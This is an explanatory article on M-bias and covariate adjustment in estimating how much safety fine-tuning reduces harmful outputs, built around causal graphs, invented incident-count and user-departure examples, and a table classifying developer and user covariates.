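# M-bias in estimates of the effect of safety fine-tuning from comparisons of deployed models

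## What M-bias is, and where it could arise between deployed models

M-bias is an error in the estimate of a causal effect that an analyst introduces by adjusting for the wrong background variable. It can arise when two unrelated, unmeasured factors both influence that variable, and one also influences the supposed cause while the other influences the result. Adjusting for the variable, which means comparing only cases that are alike on it, then creates a connection between the supposed cause and the result that the cause did not produce. The estimate would have been correct without the adjustment. The name comes from the causal diagram, which is shaped like the letter M.

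M-bias could arise when an analyst compares deployed AI models, meaning models that people outside the developer can use through a service or as downloadable weights. Developers, the companies or groups that train and release the models, differ in how much they train a model after pretraining to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. This safety fine-tuning uses the same methods as alignment training in general. According to *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), the developer often first fine-tunes the model on curated pairs of prompts and responses, then adapts it to people's preferences between alternative outputs.

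The clean way to measure how much safety fine-tuning reduces harmful behaviour would be to train the same model many times, with and without it, and compare the averages. Outsiders cannot do that with frontier models, because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Researchers therefore often work with existing models and what their developers have disclosed about them. But the developers did not decide at random how much safety fine-tuning each model got. Models with heavy and light safety fine-tuning will therefore differ in other ways too, and the analyst has to choose which of those differences to adjust for.

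### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing of assumptions about what causes what. Researchers had long used such graphs informally when *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) introduced the formal version to epidemiology. Each variable is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that the first variable may directly affect the second, and a missing arrow means that it has no direct effect. A path is any route along the arrows between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point.

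The treatment, T, is the variable whose effect the analyst wants to know, and the outcome, Y, is the result. Any other recorded variable is a covariate. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) builds everything else from three patterns.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, safety fine-tuning makes a model refuse more requests, which lowers the number of harmful outputs. This reduction is part of the effect under study, and an analyst who compares only models with equal refusal rates leaves it out of the estimate.

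In a fork, one variable affects two others. If those two are the treatment and the outcome, the variable is a confounder, and it makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Frauen and colleagues describe a system that sends harder questions to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse than the smaller one in the system's logs. König and colleagues give calendar time as another example. Newer models have newer architectures, but a range of evidence suggests that their training data is also closer to the benchmark tasks, so a gain from the data can be mistaken for a gain from the architecture.

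A confounder lies on a back-door path, which is a non-causal route between treatment (T) and outcome (Y) that starts with an arrow into the treatment, as in T ← confounder → Y. Adjusting for the confounder closes the path, whether by regression, by matching or weighting cases, or by restricting the sample to cases with the same value of the confounder. For example, if the analyst compares models only on questions of equal difficulty, difficulty can't explain why one model does worse.

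The remaining pattern is the collider (A → C ← B), where C is a common effect of A and B. Unlike in the other patterns, the path through C starts closed, and adjusting for C opens it.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a school that selects pupils for academic and sporting ability. In a version with invented numbers, 400 pupils apply, of whom 100 are strong at both schoolwork and sport, 100 only at schoolwork, 100 only at sport, and 100 at neither. The two talents are unrelated among all applicants, since half of the strong students and half of the weak ones are good at sport. The school admits everyone with at least one talent. Among the 300 pupils admitted, half of the strong students are still good at sport, but all of the weak ones are, since that is how they got in. Anyone who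 studies only these pupils will find that academic weakness goes with sporting strength, entirely because admission removed the applicants with neither talent.

The same thing happens when an analyst picks a sample for convenience. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a toy example in which medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are assumed to be unrelated. Students who use a random sample of patients find no link, but those who use only rheumatology clinic patients find that gout seems to protect against rheumatoid arthritis, because a clinic patient without one condition is more likely to have the other.

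Cinelli and colleagues add that adjusting for an effect of the collider also partly opens the path. In the school example, restricting the sample to people who own the school's tie would introduce nearly as much bias as restricting it to pupils.

### The M-structure

So far the two causes of the collider have been the variables of interest themselves. In an M-structure they sit one step further back. Call the unmeasured factors U1 and U2 and the covariate M. The graph has four arrows, apart from any real effect of T on Y:

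- U1 → T
- U1 → M
- U2 → M
- U2 → Y

With U1 and U2 drawn in a row above T, M and Y, the arrows form the letter M. The only back-door path is T ← U1 → M ← U2 → Y. Two arrowheads meet at M, so M is a collider, the path is closed, and there is no need to adjust for any variable.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, describe how such data arise in three steps. First, U1 and U2 are drawn independently. Then M is generated from both, possibly with random noise. Finally, T is generated from U1 and Y from U2, each with random noise. T has no effect on Y in their version, and a regression of Y on T correctly gives zero on average. Adding M to the regression makes the average estimate nonzero.

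M is a pre-treatment covariate, meaning its value is set before the treatment happens. A common rule of thumb treats such covariates as safe to adjust for, though statisticians still dispute how far to follow it. M also looks like a confounder because it correlates with both the treatment and the outcome. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that adjusting for a pre-treatment covariate can bias an estimate that would have been correct without the adjustment.

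Cinelli and colleagues give an example from the study of social networks. Suppose a researcher studies pairs of friends to learn whether one person's civic engagement affects the other's later engagement. Whether two people become friends depends on the character of each, such as how altruistic they are, and each person's character also affects their own engagement. Friendship is then the M in the middle. Looking only at friends makes the two people's characters correlated, and therefore their engagement too, even if neither influenced the other.

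### An example with incident counts

No published work appears to apply M-bias to safety fine-tuning, so the application has to be reasoned from the graphs and from work on nearby questions. König and colleagues come closest, treating research on AI models as causal inference and identifying a collider in the decision to publish a model's score. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) deals with a related mistake. It compares a model before and after a safety stage on 8,139 ambiguous questions from a test for stereotypes. The usual measure is the share of stereotyped answers among the questions that the model answers. Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and 517 of those 535 were to questions that had drawn a stereotyped answer before the safety stage. But the safety stage also changed which questions the model answered, so the two shares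 describe different sets of questions, and their difference does not isolate a change in the model's preferences. The treatment itself creates this selection problem, whereas M-bias can arise from a covariate that the treatment never affected.

A hypothetical example can stand in for the missing case study. The variables are these:

- T, the intensity of safety fine-tuning that a developer gives its current model
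- Y, the rate of harmful outputs when people use that model
- U1, the developer's caution
- U2, its users' appetite for risky requests
- M, the number of incidents reported for the developer's previous model

Caution leads a developer to do more safety fine-tuning (U1 → T). It also led the developer to guard its previous model better, which reduced incidents (U1 → M). Users who like risky requests caused more incidents with the previous model (U2 → M), and they draw more harmful outputs from the current one (U2 → Y). Outsiders can't measure caution or appetite for risk directly, but they can count incident reports for the previous model, which predate the current model's fine-tuning. Many analysts would readily adjust for this count, reasoning that a developer with a bad record should be compared with others that have a bad record.

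Suppose there are four equally common kinds of developer, and that heavy safety fine-tuning prevents one harmful output per 1,000 conversations. All numbers are invented.

| Developer | Users' requests | Incidents, previous model | Safety fine-tuning, current model | Harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Mild | 10 | Heavy | 1 |
| Cautious | Risky | 20 | Heavy | 3 |
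| Careless | Mild | 20 | Light | 2 |
| Careless | Risky | 30 | Light | 4 |

Without adjustment, the models with heavy fine-tuning average 2 harmful outputs and those with light fine-tuning average 3. The difference, minus 1, is the true effect. The path T ← U1 → M ← U2 → Y is closed at M. Cautious and careless developers have the same mix of users, so a developer's caution does not predict what users request.

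Adjusting for incidents means comparing developers with the same number of incidents. The developers with 10 incidents all did heavy fine-tuning and those with 30 all did light, so only the developers with 20 allow a comparison. Among them, heavy fine-tuning goes with 3 harmful outputs and light with 2, a difference of plus 1, so safety fine-tuning now seems to cause harm. A linear regression that includes the incident count gives the same difference.

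The reason is the same as in the school example. A cautious developer reaches 20 incidents only if its users make risky requests, and a careless one stays at 20 only if its users make mild ones. Among developers with the same count, caution is therefore associated with risky users, though the two are unrelated among developers as a whole. Since cautious developers also fine-tune more heavily and risky users get more harmful outputs, holding the count fixed opens the whole path from T to Y.

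The example is extreme because caution and users' requests fully determine the incident count. Real counts also depend on luck and on how much attention journalists pay, which weakens the link. The size of the bias depends on the strength of all four arrows, and it is often small.

The direction of the bias is not obvious either. The count covers only reported incidents, and a cautious developer may look harder for problems and publish more of what it finds. If caution adds 10 incidents to the count instead of removing 10, cautious developers have 30 incidents with mild users and 40 with risky ones, while careless developers still have 20 and 30. The two groups then overlap only at 30 incidents, where cautious developers with mild users are compared with careless developers with risky users. In that comparison, heavily fine-tuned models have 1 harmful output and lightly fine-tuned models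 have 4. The adjusted difference is minus 3, which is three times the real benefit. An analyst who is unsure whether caution raises or lowers the count therefore can't tell whether adjusting for it makes safety fine-tuning look better or worse than it is.

### Common effect or common cause

All of this depends on M being a common effect of the two unmeasured factors. If M were their common cause, the advice would be the opposite.

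A different covariate, the market (M) that a developer mainly sells to, is a confounder. A developer that sells to hospitals has reason to be cautious (U1), and its users seldom make risky requests (U2). M therefore affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the path is T ← U1 ← M → U2 → Y. No arrowheads meet on this path, so it is open before any adjustment. Heavy safety fine-tuning would be associated with few harmful outputs even if it had no effect, because developers whose users make fewer risky requests would do more of it. Comparing developers within the same market closes the path and removes this bias.

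Both covariates predate the fine-tuning and correlate with the treatment and the outcome. An analyst generally can't tell from the correlations among T, M and Y which kind of covariate they have. They need to know whether caution and users' tastes produced the covariate, as with the incident count, or whether the covariate produced the caution and the users, as with the market.

The incident count is not a clean case either, because an M-structure requires four arrows to be present and certain others to be absent. A developer with many incidents may respond with more safety fine-tuning, which would add an arrow from M to T. News of the incidents may attract people who want to break the next model, which would add an arrow from M to Y. A cautious developer may also filter its model's outputs, so that caution reduces harm by a route other than training.

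The assumption that U1 and U2 are independent is harder still to defend. Ding and Miratrix doubt it in the standard examples, where the two factors are often traits of the same person, and they cite the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that social science has "(almost) no true zeros". A developer's caution and its users' appetite for risk can be dependent even though they belong to different parties, because users choose their developer. People who want help with risky requests may well leave a cautious developer for a more permissive one, and a developer may set its policy with its customers in mind. Any such dependence between a developer's choices and the kind of users it has is entanglement, and it opens a back-door path that does not pass through the incident count. The comparison without adjustment is then biased too, and the analyst has to judge which of the two estimates is closer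 to the truth.

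## Stating which effect is to be estimated

Whether adjusting for a covariate does harm depends on which effect the analyst wants to know. König and colleagues define the effect of a change in training through potential outcomes, meaning the results that the same model would have with the change and without it. They start from a training recipe, ψ, which covers everything the developer controls, such as the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to that recipe. If y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) the outcome without it, the recipe-specific treatment effect is

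τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E is the average over whatever randomness the developer can't control. If a adds safety fine-tuning and y is the rate of harmful outputs, a negative τ means that safety fine-tuning makes this particular model less harmful.

Comparing existing models with and without safety fine-tuning gives its average effect if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcome if both had received it, and also if neither had.

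M-bias arises when adjusting for a variable destroys exchangeability. In the example with incident counts, cautious and careless developers would both average 2 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations under heavy fine-tuning, so they are exchangeable. Among the developers with 20 incidents, however, the cautious one would have 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations under the same fine-tuning, and the careless one would have 1.

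The formula works for any a and y. The analyst still has to say what they stand for, and different answers give different effects.

### Models or conversations

In an observational study of AI models, each training run is one observation, as König and colleagues point out. Few large models have public documentation, so an analyst has dozens of cases at best. A usage log records real conversations in which users chose the model and wrote the prompts. It can contain millions of conversations, but counting each one as a case would overstate the number of observations.

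All conversations with a model share the same safety fine-tuning. Another million of them would give a more precise estimate of that model's rate of harmful outputs, but wouldn't show what the rate would have been after different training. An analyst who compares logs from six heavily and six lightly fine-tuned models therefore has only twelve cases, however long the logs are.

Conversations are a sensible unit when the treatment varies between conversations. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied whether users carry on after a model refuses a request. Models' outputs are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev could therefore compare conversations within a single model. But conversations by the same person are not independent, and accounting for this made the standard error more than six times as large for one model with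 10,130 users.

Frauen and colleagues also define potential outcomes for single queries, as the results we would see if every query went to a given model. Sending the same queries to two models shows how much the models differ, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning, because the difference also includes the effects of their architectures and pretraining data.

When models are the unit of analysis, the analyst must still decide how much weight to give each one. In *CRT-Estimands Framework*, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) give guidance for trials that assign whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, to a treatment. They ask investigators to state whether they want to estimate the average effect over individuals or over groups.

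The average effect over models can differ greatly from the average over conversations. Suppose nine models have 1 million conversations each and a tenth has 91 million. Safety fine-tuning prevents 3 harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations in each of the nine and 1 per 1,000 in the tenth. The average over models is 2.8 per 1,000, while the average over conversations is about 1.2. A regulator who cares about total harm needs the average over conversations. A developer wondering what to expect from its next model may learn more from the average over models, provided that its recipe resembles theirs.

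### What to compare with

Nearly all major commercial models get some safety fine-tuning. Major open-weight families, whose weights anyone can download, typically get it too, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Analysts therefore have to find a control elsewhere, and three kinds are available.

A pretraining-only model has had no further training by its developer. Such models are rare in usage logs, and Kireyev's two logs include only one among their 15 models. A lightly trained release has had some safety fine-tuning by its developer, but less than others. Nobody appears to have counted these, perhaps because there is no agreed line between light and heavy training.

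The remaining kind is a community variant, a model whose safety training has been removed by someone other than the developer. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original variants published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or less than 2%. The repackaged copies should not count as extra cases, since repackaging a model does not repeat its training.

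The treatment depends on which model is the control. If the control is a pretraining-only model, the treatment is everything the developer did after pretraining, including teaching the model to follow instructions. If it is a lightly trained release, the treatment is the additional safety fine-tuning. If it is a community variant, the comparison is between a model that kept its safety training and one from which someone tried to remove it. That attempt may leave traces of the training or damage something else in the model.

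Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, show how much this matters. They gave the same test prompts to several versions of a Llama model with about one billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points above or below the developer's instruction-tuned release three of these versions scored. Higher scores are better.

| Version | Safety | Knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
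| Pretraining-only model | −17.5 | −13.5 |
| Variant with refusals removed | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| A community fine-tune for other purposes | +6.2 | −5.4 |

An analyst who used the pretraining-only control would attribute 17.5 points of safety to the developer's training, and one who used the variant without refusals would attribute 1.9. In the first comparison the models also differ greatly in general ability, so the 17.5 points can't be the effect of safety fine-tuning alone. The smaller figure doesn't prove that safety fine-tuning did little, because removing the refusals may have left much of it in place. Both figures come from a single small model, and the gaps could be different in a large one.

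Pooling such controls violates consistency, the condition that a model which received treatment a shows the outcome y(a). Consistency requires a treatment to be defined unambiguously. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, after which breastfeeding can last weeks or months and can be exclusive or supplemented. If the versions have different effects, the analyst is comparing different treatments under the same label, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* notes. Similarly, y(∅) has no single value when all three controls are in one untreated group.

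Heavy safety fine-tuning takes different forms, as refusals do. Kireyev found that in a November 2023 version of GPT-4, a terse refusal made users 16.6 percentage points less likely to continue, and a long one 9.6 points less likely. Kireyev treats the overall result as an average over the refusals the model gives. An analyst of safety fine-tuning can similarly estimate the average effect of the forms in use, but that average will change when developers change their methods.

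The choice of control also changes the causal graph. In the incident example, caution (U1) determines whether a developer does heavy or light fine-tuning. When the control is a community variant, an outsider decided to remove the training, and the original developer's caution may have had little to do with that decision. The arrow U1 → T is most plausible when the control is a lightly trained release, so M-bias is most naturally a concern in that comparison.

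### Fixed prompts and real conversations

The outcome in the incident example was harmful outputs in real use. Many evaluators instead run a fixed-prompt test, in which every model answers the same prompts, chosen by the evaluator. Fixing the prompts removes one arm of the M.

A model's own users do not write the prompts in the test. Their appetite for risky requests (U2) may have caused incidents with the previous model, but it cannot affect the current model's answers, so there is no arrow U2 → Y. Adjusting for incidents still links caution to U2, but the path does not continue from U2 to the outcome.

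Suppose half of the evaluator's prompts are mild and half are risky, and the models respond to them as they did to users in the incident example. Every heavily fine-tuned model then gives 2 harmful outputs per 1,000 answers, and every lightly fine-tuned model gives 3. Among the developers with 20 incidents, the difference is minus 1, the same as without adjustment. In real use, adjusting for the incident count changed the difference to plus 1.

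Pretraining data, another unmeasured factor, can supply the missing arm of the M. A developer may train its previous and current models on mostly the same data. If that data contains a lot of dangerous technical material, it may have led to incidents with the previous model and may also make the current one give more harmful answers in the test. The path T ← U1 → M ← pretraining data → Y is again an M, as long as the developer's caution did not influence the data. Users can also affect the test indirectly if the developer trains the current model on their past conversations.

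Even when the test prompts are fixed, the definition of y has to name the prompts and the judge, because the estimated effect can depend on both. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. One automated judge assessed whether an answer complied with the request, and another assessed whether it was harmful. Their conclusions about how fine-tuning affected safety changed with the collection and the judge. Some models had learned to reply with a single character, and the harmfulness judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The same could happen with pretraining-only controls, which often continue a prompt instead of answering it.

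A fixed-prompt test measures the effect on the evaluator's prompts, which may be very different from those real users send. An analyst needs usage logs, where the arrow U2 → Y is present, to learn how much harm a model does in use.

Kireyev's results show that outcomes in logs can depend strongly on who is asking and what they ask. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 in a sample with a higher share of risky prompts. For Koala-13b, users continued 21 points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for prompt content. Harmful outputs probably depend on the prompt even more directly than users' decisions to continue do.

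In the definition by König and colleagues, the training recipe determines the outcome up to chance. This definition works for a fixed-prompt test, but in real use the outcome also depends on the users, who are not part of the recipe. The analyst therefore has to say which users the effect refers to.

### Users who leave

Safety fine-tuning can itself change who those users are. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user pool for which Kireyev obtained precise estimates, a refusal clearly lowered the chance that the user sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Kireyev measured only whether people dropped out of the conversation, which is a smaller step than leaving the service for good. Still, it would be surprising if no one who met frequent refusals went elsewhere.

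Suppose an analyst adjusts for the share of a model's conversations that involve risky requests, measured after the model's release. If users have left because the model refused their requests, that share is partly a result of the safety fine-tuning. The causal graph then has an arrow from T to the covariate, and adjusting for the covariate causes post-treatment bias.

Post-treatment bias is easy to confuse with M-bias because in both cases the analyst adjusts for a common effect. Deciding by coin toss which models get heavy fine-tuning would remove M-bias but not post-treatment bias. The developer's caution would no longer affect T, but users whose requests were refused would still leave, so adjusting for the later user mix would still distort the estimate.

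Trials that randomly assign whole groups to a treatment have this problem. *Methodological bias in cluster randomised trials* describes one in which medical practices trained in treating back pain then recruited more patients than the others, probably because the training also covered how to recognise back pain. Schochet (2022), in *Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects for Clustered RCTs*, deals with trials in which improving a service changes who receives it, so comparisons of the recipients are hard to interpret.

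An example with invented numbers separates the effects involved. A developer's users hold 12,000 conversations a day with a lightly fine-tuned model. Heavy fine-tuning would prevent one harmful output per 1,000 conversations for every kind of user, as in the incident example. It would also drive away everyone with a casual interest in risky requests and a third of those determined to get an answer.

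| Users | Harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, light | Harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations, heavy | Conversations, light | Conversations, heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 2 | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Risky, casual | 3 | 2 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Risky, determined | 5 | 4 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Write Y(t, g) for the model's rate of harmful outputs with fine-tuning t and user mix g, and G(t) for the mix that results from fine-tuning t. Two effects are then possible:

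- With users held fixed: Y(heavy, G(light)) − Y(light, G(light)) = 2 − 3 = −1
- In total, including departures: Y(heavy, G(heavy)) − Y(light, G(light)) = 1.75 − 3 = −1.25

The total effect is larger because the heavily fine-tuned model has also lost users who drew more harmful outputs than average. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The effect with users held fixed is closer to what people usually mean by a safer model, while the total effect is how much the model's own record of harmful outputs will change.

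Adjusting for the share of risky conversations gives neither effect. After the departures, a quarter of the conversations with the heavily fine-tuned model are risky, all of them from determined users. The analyst compares it with a lightly fine-tuned model that has the same share of risky conversations, but only half of those are from determined users and the rest are from casual ones. The lightly fine-tuned model averages 2.5 harmful outputs, so the difference is minus 0.75. This understates the benefit because the two models have different mixes of risky users. An analyst who could tell casual users from determined ones could compare users of the same type and get the correct difference of minus 1.

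The adjusted difference can also overstate the effect with users held fixed. If all the determined users and a third of the casual ones leave, it is minus 1.25. Kireyev offers some evidence that determined users persist. In a pool of risky prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. But those users also have the most reason to look for a more permissive model later.

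It also matters where the lost conversations go. With light fine-tuning, the 12,000 conversations produce 36 harmful outputs a day. With heavy fine-tuning, the 8,000 that stay with the developer's model produce 14. If the other 4,000 move to a lightly fine-tuned competitor, they produce another 14, for a total of 28. Harmful outputs to this group of users then fall by 8 a day, but would have fallen by 12 if everyone had stayed. The competitor's rate of harmful outputs may also rise, which makes the heavily fine-tuned model look better by comparison. This effect on the competitor violates another condition that König and colleagues list, that the treatment of one model must not affect the outcome of another.

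Kahan and colleagues set out ways to handle people who change groups during a trial, and three of them apply here. Investigators can follow everyone and count their results wherever they end up, which gives the reduction of 8. They can ask what would have happened if nobody had moved, which gives 12. Or they can restrict the question to people who would have stayed under either treatment, as in the paper's example of a school health programme trial. In the example with departing users, the effect on those who would stay is again minus 1 per 1,000 conversations. An analyst can't identify these people directly, because each of them uses only one version of the model.

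An analyst can avoid post-treatment bias by measuring the user mix earlier, among the users of the developer's previous model. The current model's fine-tuning can't have changed that mix unless users knew of it in advance. But the previous model also refused requests, at a rate that reflected the developer's caution. The earlier mix can therefore be a common effect of the developer's caution and the users' tastes, which would put it in the middle of an M.

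## Classifying the covariates that describe developers and users

The previous model's user mix is only one of the covariates that an analyst could record about a developer. To find out what adjusting for a covariate would do, the analyst needs to answer three questions about it:

- When did it take its value, before the safety fine-tuning or after it?
- What causes it?
- What does it cause?

The timing rules out some arrows. A covariate that took its value before the fine-tuning can't be a mediator, meaning a step on a causal path from the treatment (T) to the outcome (Y). Its causes and effects supply the other arrows, and the analyst can then classify it:

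- A confounder causes both T and Y.
- An M-collider is a common effect of the developer's caution (U1) and its users' appetite for risky requests (U2), and affects neither T nor Y.
- The middle covariate of a butterfly structure is a common effect of U1 and U2 and also a confounder. Adjusting for it closes one back-door path and opens another.
- A mediator carries part of the effect of T on Y.
- A cause of treatment only affects Y through T and in no other way. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for it removes no bias and can make the estimate less precise. In linear models it also enlarges any bias that an unmeasured confounder has already caused.

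Cinelli and colleagues also show that a covariate can be worth adjusting for even if it is not a common cause of T and Y. If it lies between an unmeasured confounder and either T or Y, adjusting for it closes the path through that confounder. The table below counts such covariates as confounders.

The verdicts apply to harmful outputs in real use, with lightly trained releases as the control. "Caution" and "users" stand for U1 and U2.

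| Covariate | Before the fine-tuning? | Arrows in from | Arrows out to | Verdict | Arguable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer identity | Yes | None that matter here | Caution, users, pretraining data | Confounder | No |
| Base-model family | Yes | Developer | T, Y | Confounder | Only the arrow to T |
| Capability before fine-tuning | Yes | Compute, calendar time, developer | T, Y | Confounder | Only the direction of its effect on Y |
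| Capability after fine-tuning | No | T, capability before | Y | Mediator | Yes: it can stand in for capability before if fine-tuning hardly changes it |
| Training compute | Yes | Developer, calendar time | Capability before | Confounder | Yes: it may add nothing if capability before is known |
| Release date | No, shortly after | Calendar time, T | None of its own | Confounder, as a stand-in for calendar time | Slightly: safety work can delay a release |
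| Open or closed weights | Usually | Caution, users | T, Y | Butterfly | Yes: an ordinary confounder if users have no influence on it |
| Intended market | Usually | Developer's plans | Caution, users | Confounder | Yes: a collider if caution and existing users determine it |
| Previous model's user mix | Yes | Caution, users | T, Y | Butterfly | Yes: an M-collider if it affects neither T nor Y |
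| Previous model's incident count | Yes | Caution, users | T, Y | Butterfly | Yes: an M-collider if it affects neither T nor Y |

When the outcome is harm in real use, none of the ten covariates affects only the treatment. In a fixed-prompt test, the intended market can affect only the treatment, because it still influences how cautious the developer is, but the people in that market no longer write the prompts.

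### Release date

Calendar time is the documented confounder in studies of public models. In König and colleagues' causal graph for architectures and benchmark scores, calendar time affects both architecture and training data, and training data affects the score. They note that researchers have seldom used causal methods to remove such bias, and suspect that missing data is part of the reason, since analysts can only adjust for confounders that have been recorded. Developers often keep their training data secret, but release dates are public, so analysts can use them as a proxy for whatever changed over time.

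The same graph fits safety fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Newer models violated medical ethics less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The trend held separately for open-weight and closed models. In a regression on 45 open-weight models, a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 percentage points lower, controlling for model size.

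The regression had no measure of safety fine-tuning, so the 13 points combine the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of everything else that changed, such as pretraining data. Comparing models from the same period removes the changes that all developers shared, but not the differences between developers.

A model is released after fine-tuning, and a developer that does more safety work may release later. The date pretraining ended would be a better covariate where the developer discloses it. The error from using the release date is probably small, since a delay of a few months matters little when the release dates span several years.

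### Capability and compute

Capability can increase or decrease harmful behaviour. A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request, but its answer is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Developers may also give more safety fine-tuning to capable models because they consider such models more dangerous. Capability before fine-tuning would then affect both T and Y.

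Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely safety scores track capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on several capability benchmarks and calculated the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum, which they used as a capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark.

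Many of the correlations were high. For MT-Bench, in which an AI judge rates answers to 80 questions, the correlation was 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two answers, both correlations were about 0.62. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as the capability benchmarks were to each other. An analyst who ignored capability could credit safety fine-tuning with gains that came from a larger model.

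But both tests measure which answers people or AI judges prefer, and a model that answers ordinary questions well can still help with harmful ones. Later work on harmful behaviour found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents behave dangerously, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between capability and safety depends on the safety test and on the models. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. They measured safety by whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and, separately, by whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The table shows the rank correlations.

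| Safety measure | 21 models | 40 or 41 models | Average within developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.26 |

The changes between the smaller and the larger set could be due to chance, and so could much of the rest, since the within-developer averages cover only six developers. But there is no sign of the consistently strong link that Ren and colleagues found for MT-Bench.

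Capability can be a confounder even when it is only weakly correlated with harm. Suppose more capable models would do more harm than less capable ones with the same safety fine-tuning, but developers give the more capable models more of it. The two influences could cancel, leaving no correlation between capability and harm. A comparison that didn't adjust for capability would still understate the benefit of safety fine-tuning.

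A strong correlation can also mislead. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model had more general knowledge in the language, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03. Nearly all of the original correlation therefore came from differences between the models or between the languages, and the models differ in much more than capability.

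These studies mostly measured capability after fine-tuning, because users can test that in a released model. If safety fine-tuning changes capability, and capability changes harm, adjusting for capability after fine-tuning removes part of the effect under study. It also opens a path through the unmeasured capability before fine-tuning, T → capability after ← capability before → Y. Both errors may be small, since Han and Takahashi's variant of Llama without refusals scored almost as well as the original on knowledge and reasoning. Still, an analyst should prefer the score of the pretraining-only model where the developer has released one. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 such models separately.

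Training compute is a possible substitute because it predates the fine-tuning, but its usefulness depends on how closely capability follows it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the variation. The developer's identity explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models they included, and the release period between 3% and 10%. Adjusting for compute alone would therefore leave much of the confounding by capability. Developers of closed models also often keep their training compute secret.

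### Developer, base model and weights

Developer identity captures everything lasting about a developer, including its caution, usual customers and data sources. Comparing only models from the same developer holds all of this constant, even though the analyst can't measure it.

Developers seem to differ in safety for reasons other than capability. When Wang and colleagues compared seven developers after adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in ranks on blackmail and leaks and 57% on jailbreaks. Some of this variation would arise by chance with so few models from each developer. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2% and suggests that providers may differ in their tolerance of risk. Risk tolerance is close to what U1 stands for, but nobody measured it.

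Nakao and Takemoto found the opposite among open-weight models. After they adjusted for size and release date, model family explained almost none of the remaining variation in violations. They treat this as only suggestive because the regression covered just four families. The regression also left out closed models, whose developers could have larger lasting differences in caution.

Models from the same developer can still differ widely. Mertens and colleagues found that, after adjusting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into capability 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. And if a developer gives all its models similar safety fine-tuning, comparing them can't show the effect of that fine-tuning.

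The base-model family (models that share an architecture and much of their pretraining data) is a narrower covariate. It may not itself influence how much safety fine-tuning a developer does, but the path T ← developer → family → Y is still open because the developer chooses both the fine-tuning and the pretraining data. Adjusting for the family closes that path but leaves the paths through the developer's users open.

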